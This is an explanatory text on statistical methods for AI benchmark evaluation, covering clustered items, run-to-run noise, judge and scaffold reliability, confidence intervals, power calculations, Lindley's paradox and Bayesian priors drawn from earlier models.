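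In real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions were worth about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were worth about 700. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10. An evaluator has to calculate the correction from the results, because the number of groups alone doesn't determine its size.

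Tasks in software benchmarks are also grouped. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from open-source projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, they come from only 12 code repositories, and 850 of them concern a single project, Django. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a hand-checked version whose 500 tasks also come from 12 repositories. An evaluator whose prior concerns software repair in general should treat these tasks as detailed evidence about 12 projects, because a model that knows Django unusually well will do well on hundreds of them for the same reason.

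### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The value of repeated runs depends on what the prior is about. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on the fixed items of one benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

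Benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The only uncertainty comes from randomness within items, which the evaluator can make as small as desired by repeating runs. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten runs on each of ten items measure the average success rate on those items as precisely as 150 independent trials would, but they are equivalent to only 25 trials for estimating the average across the wider population of items. The same results can therefore outweigh a prior about accuracy on the benchmark while barely shifting a prior about accuracy on the wider population.

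A forecast that a model will score 80% on a named benchmark is about benchmark accuracy, so repeated runs are the right way to test it. The same is true of a safety commitment that names a fixed list of tasks. In the running example, the evaluator's 10% prior is about generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole class of hard tasks from which the ten tasks were sampled. Once the evaluator has run each of the ten a few times, only new tasks can change that prior much more.

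Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). According to NIST's summary, estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were similar, but their margins of error were quite different. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions, but the data weren't enough to establish a difference on questions of that kind in general. Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy by fitting a statistical model of question difficulty, which required extra assumptions about the data.

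The study also found that benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much information a repeated run adds. A group of the tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. The models answered each table question more consistently, and their success varied more from one table question to another. Repeated runs are therefore more correlated on the table questions, so an evaluator who wants to generalize has more reason to add new table questions than to repeat existing ones.

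Confusing the two kinds of accuracy can make an interval too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval an evaluator would get by treating all five runs of their 99 problems as 495 independent trials. It was typically about half as wide as it should be for accuracy on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on the 99 problems themselves.

### Run-to-run noise in 60,000 attempts

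In the largest of these repeated-run studies, Bjarnason and colleagues measured accuracy on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which some models may have partly seen in training. They tested twelve configurations, which combined three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings.

The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who ran the evaluation once, as most papers do, could have reported any of the ten scores. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. An improvement from 31% to 33% on single runs may therefore be entirely due to chance.

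Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores more consistent. For all six combinations of model and scaffold, they varied at least as much as at the temperature the model's developers suggest. Attempts diverged later, but still early on. For one agent, the median point of first difference between two attempts moved from the 5th token to the 56th. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, and then it searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. Only the attempt that searched the directory fixed the bug. Lower temperatures also changed what the evaluation measured, as Miller warned. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other, while another model's scores hardly changed.

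In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and likewise found that the variation persisted at temperature zero. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of the variation in individual results. This supports treating trials on different items within a run as independent, since an unusually good result on one item doesn't seem to come with better results on the others.

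Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With median noise, detecting a 2-point gain requires nine runs of each agent, or 4,500 attempts per agent. It requires two runs with the lowest noise they observed and 13 with the highest. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 36 runs with median noise.

These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that uncertainty. The agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks on average had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, while a score from 500 independent trials at that success rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. The corresponding variances are 2.25 and 4.5, so about half the variance lies within tasks and half between them, which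 puts ρ near 0.5. For a prior on tasks of this kind, the agent's ten runs (5,000 attempts) are therefore equivalent to about 900 independent trials, and unlimited runs would be equivalent to about 1,000. Even unlimited runs would leave a 95% margin of roughly 3 points either way, before any allowance for the tasks coming from only 12 repositories.

Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how much better one model is than another. If both models attempt the same items, much of the variation in difficulty between items cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models this way and found that the randomness within items was usually larger than the remaining variation between items.

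### Errors that all the trials share

Some errors affect every trial in an evaluation, so more runs or more questions won't average them out. Hardware is one source of these errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. An evaluator who runs every trial on one setup can't detect this effect from the results.

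The scaffold is another source of variation in scores. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a *reliability coefficient*, the share of the variance in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. On the nine benchmarks they studied most closely, the coefficient was at least 0.93 for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold. For rankings of the models themselves, across whatever scaffold a user might choose, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, the increase would be only from 0.148 to 0.153.

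Most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. But the limit itself follows from arithmetic, because adding tasks can't average out an advantage that one scaffold gives to one model on all of them. Evaluators can ignore this limit if their prior concerns a model with a stated scaffold, but if it concerns the model in general, they have to try several scaffolds, just as they would have to try several tasks to learn about a class of tasks.

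Judges create a similar limit. Many open-ended tasks have no answer that a program can check, so evaluators ask another language model to grade the responses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such judgments, most of them grades that nine judges gave to 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Some judges consistently favoured particular systems. Write S for the variance of real differences between systems and J for the variance that comes from these preferences. With one judge, the reliability coefficient approaches

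S / (S + J)

as the number of items grows, and it never gets any higher. Grading more items with the same judge is like running the same item again: it makes that judge's opinion clearer without showing whether other judges share it.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation prompts, the limit for a single judge was 0.60 when the analysis included all nine judges. Anand considers 0.8 a conventional standard for reliability, and reaching it with 30 items would take 25 judges. But the nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798, and five judges were enough to reach 0.8 with 30 items. On the three other sets of items, the limit for a single current judge was between 0.83 and 0.93. The problem is therefore manageable with good judges, but on MT-Bench a single good judge still couldn't reach 0.8, however many items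 were used.

The instructions to the judges mattered as much as the number of judges. Anand kept eight of the judges and the same MT-Bench prompts but replaced a generic grading scheme with the benchmark's own, which has a 10-point scale and some reference answers. The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, they agreed so closely that the limit rose to 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems. The judges also favored the response they saw first, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. Adding more items won't remove this bias because it affects every trial, but evaluators can largely cancel it by running each comparison in both orders.

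A repeated run may return a stored copy of an earlier response instead of a new one. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges had been storing their answers, and 99.8% of the repeated requests at first got back an exact copy. This would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the copies because the study logged an identifier for every response. Anyone who plans to count repeated runs as evidence can easily do the same.

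## Confidence intervals, significance tests and required sample size

With frequentist methods, an evaluator can calculate how many trials to run without stating a prior. The evaluator chooses either how precise the estimate should be or how small a difference the test should detect, and a formula gives the number of trials. The formulas here assume independent trials, so n means the effective sample size when runs are repeated or items are grouped.

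### The precision of a success rate

Score each trial 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true rate is p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the observed rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

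SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

By the *central limit theorem*, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, which puts 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore an approximate 95% *confidence interval*. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed rate in its place to calculate the standard error. The 95% means that if somebody repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This differs from the probability that this particular interval contains it, which would depend on a prior.

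To plan a test, set 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin m that you can accept, and solve for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

For a rate near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 96 independent trials, and a margin of 5 points takes 384, because halving the margin always quadruples the number of trials needed.

| Margin either way | True rate 50% | True rate 30% | True rate 10% |
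| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 96 | 81 | 35 |
| 5 points | 384 | 323 | 138 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 2,017 | 864 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 8,067 | 3,457 |

The 50% column is the worst case, so an evaluator with no idea of the rate can use it safely. The numbers apply separately to each subgroup the evaluator wants to report on. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of checking an automatic grader on 100 items drawn at random from a set of 1,000 in which only 20 contain defects. The sample will contain about two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

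### Intervals for very small samples

For 3 successes in 10 trials, the simple formula gives 30% plus or minus 28 points, or about 2% to 58%. For 10 successes in 10, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes don't prove that the model never fails.

The *Wilson interval*, which E. B. Wilson proposed in 1927, fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate r. This condition is a quadratic inequality in p. With s successes in n trials and z = 1.96, its solution is

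(s + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(nr(1 − r) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

Since z²/2 is 1.92, the centre of the interval is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data. It is also the posterior mean from a prior with a mean of 50% and a weight of 3.84 trials, so this frequentist interval pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%, much as a weak prior would.

The *Beta interval* does the same thing explicitly. It takes the posterior from a uniform prior, Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end to leave a 95% credible interval. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* contains every rate that an exact binomial test wouldn't reject. Its coverage is always at least 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

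| Method | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple (central limit theorem) | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 72% to 100% |
| Beta with a uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 72% to 99.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 69% to 100% |

All of these intervals are wide. The evaluator with the Beta(2,18) prior would have a much narrower interval after 3 successes in 10 trials, from 6% to 32%, but most of that precision comes from the prior.

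### The dispute over small evaluations

Miller recommends the simple interval for evaluations in general. The method works for fractional scores as well as passes and failures, and it extends easily to grouped questions and comparisons between models. Miller says it needs many questions, so the dispute is largely about how many are enough.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items to measure how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each size. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Beta intervals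 contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

The true rates came from the same uniform distribution as the Beta interval's prior, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide, though less so as the number of items grew. For an evaluator worried about overconfidence, intervals that are too wide are better than intervals that are too narrow.

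The miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% at 100 items is an average over all success rates, and the simple interval misses much more often when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 10%, the simple interval from ten trials contains it only 65% of the time, mainly because 35% of such tests have no successes and produce an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time.

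Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports larger failures of the simple interval than Bowyer and colleagues found, probably because seven of the twelve success rates in its simulations were at most 10% or at least 90%. The simple interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed at about 95% throughout. On samples from real benchmark results, the simple interval contained the true rate 85% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 100.

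Bowyer and colleagues deliberately do not say how many items make the simple interval safe. These results support that choice, because the number depends on the success rate. An evaluator hardly needs to know the number, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and is almost identical to the simple interval when there are thousands of items.

### Power and the size of a detectable difference

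Evaluators often use a significance test to judge whether a new model is better than an old one. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the two models have the same success rate. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%. This level is the rate of false alarms when there is no difference. *Power* is the probability that the test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists.

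Suppose the old model solves 50% of tasks and the new one 55%. If each model attempts its own random set of n items, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n = 0.4975/n.

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a value 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The 5-point gap therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

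n = 2.8² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Detecting a 5-point gap takes 1,560 independent items per model, or 3,120 trials in total. A 10-point gap, from 50% to 60%, takes about 385 items per model, a 20-point gap about 90, and a 2-point gap about 9,800.

With only 100 items per model, the power to detect the 5-point gap is about 11%. The observed gap would have to reach almost 14 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true improvement by a factor of almost three or more. A non-significant result would be very weak evidence that the models are equal, because it is likely whether they are equal or differ by 5 points.

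### Testing both models on the same items

Comparing two models usually takes far fewer items when both answer the same ones, because subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item cancels out the variation in difficulty they share.

*McNemar's test* does this for passes and failures. Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same 100 items and get the same result on 88 of them. Of the other 12, only the new model passes nine, and only the old model passes three. If the models were equally good, each of these 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would then happen about 15% of the time, so the new model's 6-point lead isn't significant. For a 10 to 2 split, the figure is about 4%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes the number of disagreements as the effective sample size of a paired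 comparison, because the other 88 items give no information about which model is better.

If the models disagree on a share d of the items and the true gap is δ, the number of items for 80% power is

n = 2.8² × (d − δ²)/δ².

For the comparison between 50% and 55%, this gives:

| Items on which the models disagree | Items needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (results unrelated) | 1,560 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 20% | 620 |
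| 10% | 310 |

At 20% disagreement, both models together need 1,240 trials instead of 3,120.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the reduction in required items on real results from five open models on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. For three of the pairs, Kotawala also drew samples of the recommended size from these results, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, as intended.

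Even so, many published rankings use too few items. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark was too small to give 80% power for a gap of the size observed. These included every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart, and the p-value was 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another. A barely significant result always comes from about half the items needed for 80% power. If the true gap equalled the observed one, a repeat of the test would find it significant only about half the time.

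A given gap is easier to detect between models that rarely disagree, but such models also tend to have smaller gaps. *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark, has 322 items in its main test set, and its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on only 3.6% of them. At a stricter 1% significance level and 80% power, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any two of the five is 2.8. Each language has only about 26 items, so the smallest detectable gap within a language would be 34 points for systems that disagree on a quarter of the items.

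Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which a paired test needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that a model's score on a question does not vary between attempts. Under those assumptions, the variance of the paired difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so the test should need about 730 questions. But if each model makes one pass-or-fail attempt per question, random variation between attempts raises the number to about 3,600. For most agent evaluations, 1,000 questions is therefore too few to detect a 3-point difference reliably, unless the evaluator repeats the runs.

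Some popular sample-size calculators handle only unpaired comparisons. An evaluator might try to adjust the result for a paired comparison by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models, but Kotawala shows that with three of five common formulas and tools this gives about half the correct number. For a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 items instead of 1,028.

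Comparing many models at once also raises the required number of trials, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, it multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets and found that choosing the highest scorer on 20 tickets picked the wrong prompt 43% of the time. A corrected paired analysis ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, but in 97% of samples of 80. The 97% figure may be too high, because the full pool had only 120 tickets and its results were treated as the true answer.

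### Small samples and automatic judges

When a language model grades the responses, collecting more scores shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove the model's bias, so a false difference between groups of responses looks increasingly significant.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that it is unsafe to analyse a judge's scores directly just because they agree well with human ratings, as researchers often do. For five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is plausibly because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

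In one test with real data, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47), but the models' average scores showed a highly significant one (p = 0.0002). The models' agreement with human raters was 0.66, which counts as "substantial".

The remedy is to have people grade a random subset of the responses. *Prediction-powered inference*, in its simplest form, takes the judge's average over all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the subset. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in that correction. With human ratings for 30 essays per topic, the false difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random subsets, the test gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the intended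 rate.

The number of human labels then largely determines how much the evaluation is worth. If people grade h of the N responses and the correlation between human and judge scores is ρ, the results count as roughly

h / (1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

human labels. With 30 human labels among 300 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of responses, the figure would never exceed 50. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

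### Where expectations enter a frequentist study

None of these formulas contains a prior, but the null value often comes from the evaluator's expectations. An evaluator who expects a 10% success rate based on earlier models can make 10% the null hypothesis and calculate how many trials are needed to detect a true rate of 30%. With 25 trials, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the model succeeds in six or more, and it has 81% power if the true rate is 30%.

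The Bayesian evaluator who started at odds of 1:9 needed about 55 trials for an 80% chance of reaching 9:1, more than twice as many as the significance test. The test needs fewer trials because it requires less evidence. Six successes in 25 trials are about 6 times as probable at a 30% success rate as at 10%, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 10% to only 41%. The evaluator could therefore reject 10% and still consistently think it the more likely rate. Someone who had started at 1:999 would also reject 10% on the same result, because the test does not depend on how well supported the null value was beforehand.

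The evaluator should choose the smallest difference of interest before seeing any results, and must base it on the decision that the test will inform. If a developer has promised extra safeguards at 20% and the evaluator expects 10%, the test needs to detect a 10-point rise but not a 1-point rise. Calculating power from the observed gap only restates the p-value, as Kotawala points out, although it can still help in choosing the size of the next benchmark.

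Planning the sample size also requires guessing the rate or, for a paired test, how often the models will disagree. An evaluator who expects a rate of 10% and wants a margin of 5 points would plan 138 trials. If the true rate turns out to be 30%, the result will still be valid, but the margin will be almost 8 points. Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier evaluations, and a small pilot can also provide these estimates.

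In a frequentist study, an expectation can't improve or distort the estimate as a prior can, though a poor expectation can still waste the study. Bowyer and colleagues accept that tradeoff for published benchmarks, using uniform priors so that the error bars depend only on the results. That tradeoff makes less sense for an evaluator who has ten expensive trials and hundreds of earlier ones on a very similar model.

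### Lindley's paradox

With large samples, the two approaches usually agree. The best-known exception is in tests of one exact value, such as testing whether a model that gets 5,100 of 10,000 two-choice questions right is guessing, which would make its true accuracy exactly 50%.

If the model were guessing, the standard error would be 0.5 points, so a score of 51% is two standard errors above 50%. The p-value is about 0.046, so a frequentist using the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the model is guessing.

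A Bayesian can compare the hypothesis that the model is guessing with the alternative that it has some other success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. The alternative's likelihood is an average over all its possible rates. The probability of exactly 5,100 correct answers out of 10,000 is about 0.00108 under guessing. Under the alternative, every score from 0 to 10,000 is equally probable, so the probability is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 11 to 1 in favour of guessing. Someone who started at even odds should be about 92% sure that the model is guessing.

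The conflict grows with the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) explains that the p-value depends only on how many standard errors separate the result from the null value, while the Bayes factor also depends on the number of trials. Scores of 60 out of 100, 5,100 out of 10,000 and 501,000 out of a million are all two standard errors above guessing, so they have the same p-value, but the Bayes factors in favour of guessing are about 1, 11 and 108. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives a similar case from Lindley's 1957 paper. With 16,818 observations, a frequentist can be 95% confident that the null hypothesis is false while a Bayesian who started at even odds is 95% sure that it is true.

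On the Bayesian view, the p-value ignores how surprising the result would be under the alternative hypothesis. A score of 51% is somewhat surprising if the model is guessing, but far more surprising if the model's rate could equally well have been 20% or 90%. Lindley concluded that a result significant at the 5% level means something different in a small sample than in a large one. Many frequentists would partly agree, since the Neyman-Pearson approach also gives reason to use a stricter significance level as samples grow.

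The philosopher of statistics Aris Spanos defends the frequentist reading. According to Robert, Spanos thinks the Bayes factor leads people to accept a null hypothesis that the data don't support. A true rate of 51% makes this result 7.4 times more probable than guessing does, yet the Bayes factor favours guessing because it also averages in thousands of rates that fit the data very poorly. Spanos would follow a rejection with a *severity* analysis to determine how large a departure from the null value the data justify. Robert replies that this analysis also relies on outside assumptions, because someone must judge which departures are large enough to matter.

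*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls the penalty for spreading belief over many rates the "Ockham factor", after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The size of the penalty depends on which rates the alternative includes, and here it changes the answer completely:

| Rates that the alternative allows | Bayes factor for 5,100 of 10,000 |
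| --- | --- |
| 0% to 100% | 11 to 1 for guessing |
| 50% to 100% | 5.5 to 1 for guessing |
| 45% to 55% | about even |
| 50% to 52% | 4.4 to 1 against guessing |
| exactly 51% | 7.4 to 1 against guessing |

A Bayesian evaluator therefore can't assume that a uniform alternative is harmless in this kind of test, although a uniform prior is fairly harmless for estimating a rate from so many trials. If past models with slight ability on such questions scored 51% or 52%, the alternative should put most of its probability near those scores.

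*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) argues that the paradox isn't a real problem because nobody would see a result stay at two standard errors as the sample grew. Robert agrees that if the null hypothesis is false, the distance in standard errors grows without limit and both methods eventually reject it. If the model's true rate were 51%, 40,000 questions would typically put the score four standard errors above guessing, and the Bayes factor with the uniform alternative would favour ability by about 19 to 1. This is a good reason to run more trials when the methods disagree, but it doesn't settle what to believe after the first 10,000.

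The disagreement also depends on giving one exact rate its own share of the prior probability. If the evaluator instead spreads the whole prior evenly from 0 to 100%, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% is 97.7%, in line with the frequentist result. A separate share for exactly 50% is reasonable on two-choice questions, because a model with no relevant ability will score 50% on average. It would be strange for an expectation such as "about 10% of hard tasks", since no one thinks the rate is exactly 10%. With such a prior, the evaluator should estimate the rate and check how much of the interval or posterior lies above the level that would change the decision.

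## Priors built from earlier models and related tasks

The evaluator in the running example holds a prior with a mean of 10% and a weight of 20 trials. Both numbers could come from opinion, but an evaluator who has results from earlier models can calculate them.

### Reusing an earlier model's results

Suppose an earlier model attempted 200 tasks from the class once each and solved 20. The simplest approach is to treat these trials as if the new model had produced them. This gives a Beta(20,180) prior, with a mean of 10% and a weight of 200 trials. If the new model then solves 3 of 10 tasks, the estimate of its success rate rises only to 11%, and the probability that this rate exceeds 20% stays below 0.1%.

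Reusing old results at full weight is right only if the old and new models have the same capability. *Don't Pass@k* suggests using old results as a prior when the old model is an earlier version of the new one, its uncompressed original, or the base model that the developer fine-tuned. The capability could have changed in any of these cases, and an evaluator who was sure it hadn't would have no reason to test the new model.

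### Discounting the old results

In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a compromise, the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power λ between 0 and 1. For s old successes and f old failures, this gives

(pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ)^λ = p^(λs) × (1 − p)^(λf).

The evaluator multiplies this by the prior they would have held without the old data, so each old trial counts as λ of a new one. With λ = 0.1, the 200 old trials count as 20, with 2 successes and 18 failures. If the evaluator had almost no other prior, this gives the Beta(2,18) prior of the running example, and three successes in ten trials raise the estimate to 16.7% instead of 11%. If the evaluator started from a uniform prior, the new prior is Beta(3,19), with a mean of 13.6%.

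The right discount depends on how much capability usually changes from one model to the next. Write m for the old model's success rate, n₀ for its number of independent trials, and τ for the standard deviation of the change between models. The variance of the prior is then the uncertainty about the old model plus τ², and the usual formula for the weight of a Beta distribution gives

w = m(1 − m) / (m(1 − m)/n₀ + τ²) − 1.

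For an old success rate of 10%, the weights are:

| Typical change between models (τ) | Weight of 200 old trials | Weight of unlimited old trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 105 | 224 |
| 5 points | 30 | 35 |
| 6 points | 21 | 24 |
| 10 points | 8 | 8 |

Counting 200 trials of the old model as 20 is therefore about right if success rates typically change by 6 points. As with repeated runs of the same items, more trials of the old model soon stop helping, because they can't show how the new model differs.

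Ibrahim and Chen also let the evaluator treat λ as unknown and give it its own prior. But ten new trials provide almost no information about λ. For example, three successes in ten are only 1.16 times as probable with λ = 0.1 as with full reuse. The evaluator needs results from several models to learn how much they differ.

### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* treats the capabilities of related models as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from all the models' results. Suppose six earlier models each attempted 100 tasks from the class and solved 2, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 22. Their success rates have a mean of 10% and a variance of 51.6 squared percentage points.

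Luck accounts for part of this variance. If every model had a true rate of 10%, scores from 100 trials would still have a variance of 10 × 90/100, or 9. Subtracting 9 leaves a variance of about 42.6 from real differences between the models, or a standard deviation of 6.5 points. A Beta distribution with a mean of 10% and this variance has a weight of 10 × 90/42.6 − 1, or about 20. The six earlier models therefore give the Beta(2,18) prior for a seventh.

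The same distribution also revises the estimates for models that already have results:

| Result | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 of 100 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 16% |
| No trials yet | none | 10% |

Statisticians call this pull towards the common mean *shrinkage*. An estimate based on 100 trials keeps five sixths of the model's original distance from the mean, while one based on five trials keeps only a fifth. If the six rates had varied no more than chance would produce, the estimated spread would be zero and every model would get the same estimate. If they had been scattered from 0 to 100%, each estimate would be close to the model's own score. The same calculation works for one model's results on several related kinds of task.

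Six models give only a rough estimate of the spread. A standard 95% interval for the variance of the six rates runs from about 20 to 310, so the prior weight could be anywhere from 2 to 80. After 3 successes in 10 trials, a weight of 2 gives an estimate of 27%, and a weight of 80 gives 12%. A full Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by giving the spread a prior too and averaging over its plausible values.

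### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software from the UK's AISI for such analyses of AI evaluations. The framework models the *log-odds* of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a success rate below 0% or above 100%. In the paper's simplest example, the number of successes in each domain, such as coding or reasoning, follows a binomial distribution, and the domains' log-odds follow a common normal distribution whose mean and spread have their own priors.

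They applied this model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. These estimates are close to the raw scores because pooling has little effect with so many items. The overall estimate fell midway between the two domains, whereas a plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because the reasoning items outnumber the coding ones by more than five to one.

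The harder case was GAIA, the benchmark for AI assistants. Four models attempted its 165 tasks about ten times each, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for 11,650 results in total. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model handles this pattern badly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from

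Beta(φp, φ(1 − p)).

Here p is the rate the statistical model predicts from the AI model, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task, and φ controls how much the task's actual rate varies around p. Repeats of a task have a correlation of 1/(1 + φ) around the predicted rate, so repeats add little information when φ is small. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data, the beta-binomial model beat both the binomial version and a simpler one that left out reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues therefore recommend it for agent evaluations. They also found that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

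Luettgau and colleagues argue that evaluators know something before they test a model, from other models in the same family or from the difficulty of the tasks. They think a uniform prior is often unreasonable and recommend *mildly informative* priors, which favour plausible values but are weak enough for data to overturn. They also recommend *prior predictive checks*, in which the evaluator works out what results the prior implies before looking at any. They answer the common objection to Bayesian methods, that priors are subjective, by pointing out that others can criticise a stated prior.

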